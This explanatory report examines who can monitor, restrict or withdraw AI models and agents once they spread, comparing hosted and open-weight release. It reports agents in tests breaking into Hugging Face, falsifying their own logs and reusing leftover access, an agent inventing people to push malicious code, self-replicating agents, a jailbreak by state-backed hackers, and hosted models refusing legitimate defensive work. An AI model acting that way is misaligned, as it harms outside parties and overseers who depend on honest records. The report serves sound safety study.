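# Who Controls Powerful AI Models and Agents Once They Spread Across Borders

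## What does it mean to control an AI model or agent?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The most capable models can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and, when connected to other programs, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some run only on their maker's servers, and people use them through an app. Others are files that anyone can download and run in any country.

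Controlling a model means having some or all of four practical powers: seeing how people use it, changing how it behaves, cutting off a particular user, and withdrawing it altogether. Controlling an agent, which is a model that acts through other software, can also mean deciding what it may access. The developer, the organisation that trains the model and first decides how to release it, starts with the first four powers but does not always keep them.

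### Weights, running and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

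Running a model (engineers say "inference") means loading its weights into a computer's memory and passing a request through them. This requires no training data or contact with the developer, but it does require hardware, and the amount varies widely with the model's size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). At one byte per weight, that is about 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single graphics chip can hold, so users must own or rent a cluster of costly machines. A model with eight billion weights needs about eight gigabytes, which a decent laptop has. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than ten billion weights made up about three-quarters of the downloads.

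Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. The safety report cites roughly $10,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests or let a provider detect and block them. Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without permission.

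An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most such models are not "open source" in the usual sense, because the developers hold back the training data or the full code. Outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This limitation matters a lot for science but little for control, since the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model. A hosted model, by contrast, runs on servers its provider controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Many writers call these models "closed".

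### From a model to an agent

A model on its own only produces output. To make it an agent, a programmer connects it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account, gives it somewhere to store notes, and runs it in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model a goal and a list of the tools, and the model produces a next step, such as a search or a command. The software carries out the step, records the result and sends everything back to the model for the next one. The loop repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it, and no one has to approve each step.

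The deployer is the person or organisation that puts a model or agent to use and sets its permissions. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, emphasises this role in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). A coding agent can generate a command to alter a database, he writes, but whether the command runs depends on the access that the agent, the computer and the database allow. An agent managing a website can propose deleting an article, but the publishing system determines whether it may do so, whether anyone can reverse the deletion and whether a record remains.

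Permissions of this kind work the same way whether the model is hosted or downloaded, which makes them the most portable form of control. They protect a deployer from its own agent, and they protect outsiders when the deployer is careful. But a deployer who wants to do harm will grant the agent broad permissions.

### The range of release

A developer has several options between keeping a model in-house and publishing its weights. The table compares the main ones on the four powers. The rows for hosted and open-weight models are based on the safety report's scale of access and Zhang (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The row for vetted download is inferred from who holds the file.

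| Form of release | Who can see use | Who can change the model | Who can cut off a user | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hosted app or programming interface | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Provider | Provider; customers adjust their own versions | Provider | Provider |
| Vetted download | Each recipient | Each recipient | Each recipient; the developer can only refuse new applicants | All recipients together, by deleting their copies |
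| Open weights | Whoever runs a copy | Anyone | Whoever runs a copy, for its own users | Nobody |

Providers of hosted models can and do control how people use them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The same controls can also block people with legitimate purposes. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading American hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*.

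Vetted download falls between closed and open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends controlled download for approved users as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness without the full risk. Vetting limits who holds the file, but the developer then has to rely on those users' promises instead of technical controls, and a single recipient could make the model openly available by leaking it. Theft from the developer would have the same effect, although the safety report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open Swiss model, has a weaker check. Users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading it, and the platform records their agreement.

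A developer can also move through the options in order, which is called staged release. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3. Its developer, Z.AI, first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened a programming interface, and finally published the full weights. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's own description. It could have stopped and gone back at any stage before it published the weights.

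The last step, releasing a model's weights, differs from the others because nobody can reverse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by the American company OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. It could publish a corrected version, but could not make anyone install it. Because copies cross borders as easily as any other file, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

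### Three meanings of "distributed"

People describe AI as "distributed" in three quite different situations, and the question of who can stop it has a different answer in each.

One model can exist as many copies. Lambert and Brand counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of the open models they track by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Downloads don't measure the number of copies, because automated software tests download the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and installs it on all its machines counts as one download. Nobody knows how many working copies of a popular model exist or where they are. Casper and colleagues also note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times in different jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for the result.

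If a thousand firms each run an agent with its own tools and permissions, no firm can stop another's agent. But if all the agents send their requests to one hosted model, the model's provider can stop them all by refusing to respond. The provider cannot do this when the firms run downloaded copies of the model.

Finally, in distributed training, computers at several sites train one model by exchanging updates over a network. This affects who can make a powerful model, because it reduces the need for one enormous data centre. It does not determine whether the model is released, since a company could train a model across ten sites and then keep the only copy of the weights on its own servers.

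### Who can switch off what

The developer of a hosted model is usually also its provider and can switch it off entirely. Once the developer has published the weights, it can still take down its own download page, withhold the next version, and invoke the licence. But the licence often doesn't help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models carry permissive software licences, and the most common of these, Apache 2.0, does not allow limits on use. Where limits exist, they can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

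Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face store and distribute weight files. This is different from providing hosted models in the sense above, though some platforms do both. A platform can delete a file or restrict access to it, but it is doubtful how much control this gives in practice. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. It also reported that in July the site held more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised that someone had removed their safeguards, and that many were still there.

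Cloud companies rent out the computers on which many deployers run their models, and can close a customer's account. This gives them substantial control over the use of a model the size of Kimi K3, because few people own enough hardware to run one themselves. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Cloud companies have very little control over the use of the small models that account for most downloads.

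The deployer can shut down its own agent, revoke the agent's passwords, or cut off its own customers. The user can stop using the model or agent. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is both deployer and user, so no separate deployer can cut off their access.

States mostly act through other actors, and only through those they can reach. South Korea temporarily had the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app removed from its national app stores over allegations that the company sent user data to China without consent. The removal made DeepSeek's hosted service harder to get, but it would not have affected the model's weights, which people could download elsewhere and run without the app.

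Buytaert concludes from this kind of list that open weights "do not eliminate control" but divide it among more parties, and that rules should apply to whoever holds it. He has a strong case for ordinary products, because the firm that connects a model to a customer database is better placed to prevent an accident than a developer on another continent. But most of the switches just described work on one copy or one agent at a time, and no one can withdraw the model as a whole once its weights are open. Buytaert himself accepts that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

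### An order to withdraw a model

Suppose a government learns that people are using an AI model to break into hospital networks, and it orders the developer, a company based in its territory, to withdraw the model.

If a government orders a hosted model shut down, the developer disables it on its servers, as does any cloud company that offers it under contract, and every later request fails. An agent in Kenya or Brazil stops at its next step because each step needs a new answer from the model. The agent's tools, notes and passwords remain intact, so its deployer can connect a different model and restart it. The government deals with very few companies and asks no other state for help. The effect may be wider than it wanted. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep non-Americans off two hosted models, the company took them offline for everyone because screening users was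 too complex, Dawn reported. The order cannot recover what the model has already produced, including any answers that other developers have used to train their own models.

Suppose instead that the weights have been public for three months and people in forty countries have downloaded them. The developer obeys the order and deletes its download page. The hosting platform deletes the file too, along with the re-uploaded and fine-tuned versions it can recognise, some of them under new names. The government can then order cloud companies and deployers on its own soil to stop running the model, but elsewhere it has to ask other governments to act. Each of the other thirty-nine would need a legal basis, a reason to agree, and a way to find the copies, and the developer has no list to give them. Agents already running on downloaded weights keep running unless their deployers switch them off or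 the services they log into block them.

The order still has some effect. Removal from the main platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the safety report, and a very large model is harder to run when cloud companies refuse to host it. But the people already breaking into hospitals have saved a copy, and if even one country declines to act, anyone there can upload the file again.

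## What are the dangers of releasing capable agents without control?

An agent can do damage because a person told it to, because it went beyond what its deployer allowed, or because it kept running where nobody could stop it. The evidence for these three dangers is very uneven, though people often group them together as "rogue AI". Spies have used an agent against real organisations. Agents have also broken into real companies that nobody told them to attack, although the cases described below all happened during tests. An agent that survives and spreads against everyone's wishes is still conjecture, though researchers have demonstrated several of the skills it would need.

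### When a person directs the harm

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only at a few decision points. The agent made mistakes, such as sometimes reporting that it had found login details that did not work.

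Claude is a hosted model, so the group's requests passed through servers Anthropic controlled. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out how far it went. It closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations, passed information to the authorities, and later used what it learned to improve its automatic detection. These steps came too late for the organisations already breached. This description of events comes from Anthropic itself.

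If the group had downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, it would have sent those requests to machines it controlled. The developer would have seen nothing and had no account to close. Nobody could have warned the other targets until one target noticed an intrusion in its own records, and that target would have known about one attack instead of thirty. The authorities would have had to piece the campaign together from such reports. Better detection would have protected the developer's hosted models but had no effect on the group's copy. If the group was renting hardware, the cloud company could have cut it off, but the company would have needed a reason to investigate.

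The group also had to get past Claude's safeguards, which it did by claiming the work was legitimate security testing. If Claude's weights had been public, the group could have removed the refusals itself, without the pretence. Anyone running an open-weight model can also disable any extra monitoring, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

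Safeguards on hosted models fail too. AISI found a way past those of every system it tested. But they can become much harder to bypass. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading system, and over seven hours for another released six months later. The provider also has a chance to notice an attacker who works on its servers for that long.

It is harder to say how much worse directed harm could get. AISI found that the best models of late 2025 completed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% two years earlier. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. These results are good evidence that models help people with difficult technical work, but they do not show that anyone has used an agent to cause mass casualties, and predictions that someone will are extrapolations.

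### When an agent exceeds its authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target it. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet.

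OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many with tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could use a shared store of software packages to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

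The agents reached the internet through flaws in the package store. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they gained access to the company's live systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts and services belonging to customers of other companies.

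The two reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the test online. Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked and conclude that stealing answers was not the main purpose. Within hours the agents had found a way to generate a passing answer for any task. But they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

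On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is only partly reassuring, because the written reasoning shows agents recognising that the attack was out of bounds and joining it anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that investigators found were small trials, but a company that supervises agents by reading their logs needs to be able to trust them.

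OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. When an agent got around a restriction and still produced the right result, training rewarded it, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents. Both qualities are useful in commercial products, so other developers have good reason to train for them too.

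The outside inquiry had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test, but on-call staff let the run continue. On 5 July, after the package store crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed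 to act on several warning signs.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, a separate alert about activity on OpenAI's systems started the investigation that led back to the attack. On 20 July, the companies compared their findings and discovered that they were looking at the same stolen login details.

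OpenAI then stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and cut off the research environment's outbound connections. Over the next few days it shut down the research model and locked away its weights, although it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July.

By then the attack had been over for more than two weeks. Wijk and colleagues attribute its decline on 12 July to a lack of useful results and to many agents' runs ending, including those of all the main coordinators. OpenAI had not intervened, but it was able to prevent a repeat because it held the only copies of the research model. It could not have done so if the weights had been public.

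Less than two weeks after the attack, agents at AISI also acted against outsiders, on a much smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2, both in one run |
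| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The activity started on 25 July, but AISI's security monitoring did not flag unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had general network monitoring but nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked.

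AISI cautions that no agent escaped from its sandbox, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. They had also switched off the developers' filters. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behavior, since agents also went beyond their scope in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not with part of the exercise.

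The Next Web (2026) reported that a misconfiguration left internet access open during a test of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, and that the model went online, copied the answers to the exercise and read them. It did not break into anything. News outlets reported in August that the model had escaped from an AISI sandbox, but Frontier Security, an American firm, ran the test using software that AISI gives away. AISI said that the problem came from how the firm had configured the software, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

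This is weak evidence that Kimi K3 can defeat a well-built sandbox. The case matters more because Moonshot, the model's developer, had already published the weights and so could not lock the model away afterwards as OpenAI had done. The Standard reported that Frontier Security's researchers had warned that hostile groups could use the model. The firm's founder called it "a very good hacking model", though he has some interest in raising the alarm because he runs a security company.

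A sceptic could argue that these incidents are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use, because they all happened in tests with safeguards off or something misconfigured. OpenAI's later experiments support this. When it gave its models the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding agent, their tendency to attack outside systems fell to under 1% of the earlier level. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are preliminary results from a company defending its products, but AISI also reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Ten runs in 122 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often office agents will misbehave.

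AISI discovered its incidents through monitoring, but this is only partly true of OpenAI, which learned about the break-in from its victim's announcement. If incidents come to light mainly where someone is monitoring, the number of known cases is very weak evidence about agents that nobody monitors. The safeguards that worked so well in OpenAI's experiments were added around the model. The provider of a hosted model can require them, but a person who runs downloaded weights can leave them out.

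One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to start using coordinated groups of agents deliberately. This forecast is plausible because the July agents did things together that they could not have done alone.

### When nobody can stop an agent

Outsiders may already be unable to stop an agent that someone runs at home on downloaded weights. The more serious fear is that an agent could copy itself to other people's computers and keep running even if the person who started it wanted it to stop. It would have to obtain computing power, transfer its weights, start the copy and avoid detection. An agent based on a hosted model would first have to steal the weights from its provider. One based on an open-weight model could copy the weights it was already using or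 download another copy.

AISI tests many of these skills separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 evaluations that AISI tracks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines they ran on. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. AISI had not yet found evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

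In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into a server and leave a working copy of a model on it. The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These hosted models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead.

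A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, did copy its own weights. It ran on a single data-centre chip and succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same rate as GPT-5.4. All these figures exclude attempts the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Refusals are less of an obstacle with an open-weight model.

The researchers also started one copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and gave it a single instruction. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help, it produced a chain of working copies in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The researchers then ended the experiment.

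The researchers had made it easy for the model to copy itself by giving each target one simple flaw, no defences and a chip powerful enough to run the model, and by arranging for each copy to find the next target. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic.

The agents were also following instructions, so the experiment shows that they can replicate but not that they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate unprompted, but those models were under simulated operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. Nobody knows how often this would happen in normal use.

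Size is another obstacle. At one byte per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 27 gigabytes, which a fast connection can transfer in minutes. Kimi K3 takes up about a hundred times as much. An agent would find it hard to move a model that large unnoticed, and harder still to find a cluster of machines to run it on. Small models are easier to hide but generally less capable. However, the result for Qwen3.6-27B suggests that their lower capability may not protect poorly defended servers for long.

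An agent can also cause trouble after its run has ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator control. At AISI, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. Shutting down a model does not cancel the accounts it has opened or the passwords it has shared, so someone still has to find them.

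Copies that spread by themselves would be much harder to clean up. Air and colleagues point out that containing such an agent would require disabling every copy. Their own chain of copies ran on machines from three cloud companies in four countries. They could end it easily because they had rented all the machines and knew where each one was.

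## Does publishing a powerful model do more good than harm?

Publishing most models probably does more good than harm. A small model that summarises documents on a laptop saves its users money and gives criminals little they did not already have. The disagreement is about the most capable open models, which are more useful and more dangerous. It publicly split the American AI industry in July 2026.

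### The open letter and the companies that stayed out

On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. The Trump administration was then considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says K3's release triggered an industry campaign to prevent such action. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted a letter with 25 signatories asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI and Google signed within a day, and by 28 July the letter had 77 signatories, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. They include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

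Much of the letter, which IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprints in full, is about competition and cost. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and give defenders tools comparable to those attackers use. They also admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

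Anthropic's chief executive replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He denies that his company has ever advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses, as The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports. He rejects their claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while the signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

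Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, Meta and Mistral publish open weights, and the venture capital firms on the list fund startups that struggle to afford the best hosted models. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and its critics say it talks down open ones to protect that business. OpenAI also earns its money from hosted models. It signed the letter, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* relays claims that it still lobbies against open weights. Amazon has interests on both sides, since it has invested $8 billion in Anthropic but also runs open models for its cloud customers. These interests are a good reason to give the number of signatures very little weight as evidence about safety, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

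### What people gain from open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of the benefits and attaches a caveat to most of those it lists. Several of the 25 researchers who wrote it were at organisations that publish or host open models.

Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights. They also need the same model to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments, but developers of hosted models regularly retire old versions. Safeguards can obstruct research too, and one group that wanted to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech, had to use models without safety filters. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights. Without that data, nobody can compare a model's biases with those in its sources or check whether the model was trained on a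 test question.

Open weights also spare other companies the cost of training a model. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. This saving increases competition among companies that make products from models, but it is unlikely to increase competition among the few companies that supply chips and computing power. That may help explain Nvidia's enthusiasm for open weights.

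A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in its reply to Amodei, *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. The reply describes open models as important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

An organisation with its own copy of a model is also protected if the provider raises prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, extends this argument to governments. In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, in a dispute over whether a company's usage policies should govern national security work. Grogan concludes that open weights give a state more control than a hosted model, because no vendor can take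 them away. But a vendor cannot take away a criminal group's copy either, and Grogan offers no way to protect the state's copy without also protecting the criminal group's.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a more political benefit in publishing a model's weights, because anyone who holds them can decide what the model will and won't do. With a hosted model, the developer alone makes that choice for millions of people. A greater variety of models also reduces the risk that many products will fail in the same way because they rely on the same model.

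Finally, open models can help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 after hosted models had blocked its work, which is an example of the benefit the signatories describe. But the case also points to badly designed safeguards on the hosted models, and a provider that could reliably identify defenders would remove much of the problem.

The case against open weights rests on the features that produce these benefits. Users can remove the safeguards, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer cannot see what people do with them. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can also weaken a hosted model's safeguards if the provider lets them fine-tune it, and that a cloud platform offering an open model can do some monitoring because it knows which model it is running. But a capable attacker can avoid such platforms, and there is still no way to recall the copies.

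### Marginal risk

People have misused search engines, photo editors and telephones, so knowing that someone could misuse an open model helps very little in deciding whether to publish it. Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and other means. An open model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

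They break the assessment into six steps and work through two examples, which come out very differently:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals targeting people they know or public figures |
| 2. Establish the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for this | Photo editing and face-swapping software already exist |
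| 3. Establish the existing defences | Defenders use the same tools first, and pay people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | None known in early 2024 | Fine-tuned models make it easy for non-experts to target a specific person, and there are documented victims |
| 5. Judge how easily defences can adapt | Fairly easily, since models also help defenders | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
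| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Safeguards in new models do nothing about old ones |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six do not, on their own, show that open models add to the danger, though the paper notes that this does not make them wrong. The gaps also help explain why the debate had been so bad-tempered, since researchers who thought they disagreed about open models were often assessing different steps.

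The baseline in the fourth step matters a lot. An assessor can compare an open release with no release at all, or with offering the same model as a hosted service. In the second comparison, the assessor also has to check how well the hosted model's safeguards work.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to publish a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. Its conclusions also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws comes from early 2024, before agents could carry out most of an intrusion.

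### Attacks using a DeepSeek model

On 29 October 2026, CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had kept working inside nine of the organisations after breaking in. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 organisations were compromised, but this figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

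The group used ARTEX, a freely available program that gives a model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, alongside a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person directed the agents in Mandarin throughout.

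CrowdStrike has strong evidence of how much agents add to an attack. One of its executives said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents sometimes exceeded 1,500. CrowdStrike's researchers, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, think this lets a single operator try more techniques on more targets at once. The comparison is rough, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but only a very large error could erase a difference of that size.

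The evidence on how much the open weights helped this campaign is weak. DeepSeek publishes weights and also sells a hosted service, and the press accounts do not establish which Vapor Panda used. If it used the hosted service, publishing the weights made no difference to this campaign. ARTEX's documentation also suggests that it can run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Claude Code attacks of 2025 show that a hosted model's safeguards do not always prevent this kind of campaign.

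TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm that has obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, offers better evidence on why attackers choose DeepSeek. Its chief analyst says that Western models are "highly sought-after" but take much more effort to misuse, while DeepSeek's models are fairly powerful and have very weak safeguards against hacking. Low cost and the freedom to customise the model also matter, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Customising a model is much easier with the weights, so this suggests some marginal risk from openness. But a cheap hosted model with weak safeguards would have attracted many of the same people. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. If that is right, Kimi K3, the most capable open model of the summer,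 added less to this danger than DeepSeek's older and cheaper models.

The fifth step gives some reason for optimism about defence. At one point the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software, presumably because machines with it were harder to attack unnoticed. The history of ARTEX is less encouraging. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

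### A biology trial with novices

Many people worry more about biological weapons than about hacking, but there has been much less evidence on the biological risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment so far on whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

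The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

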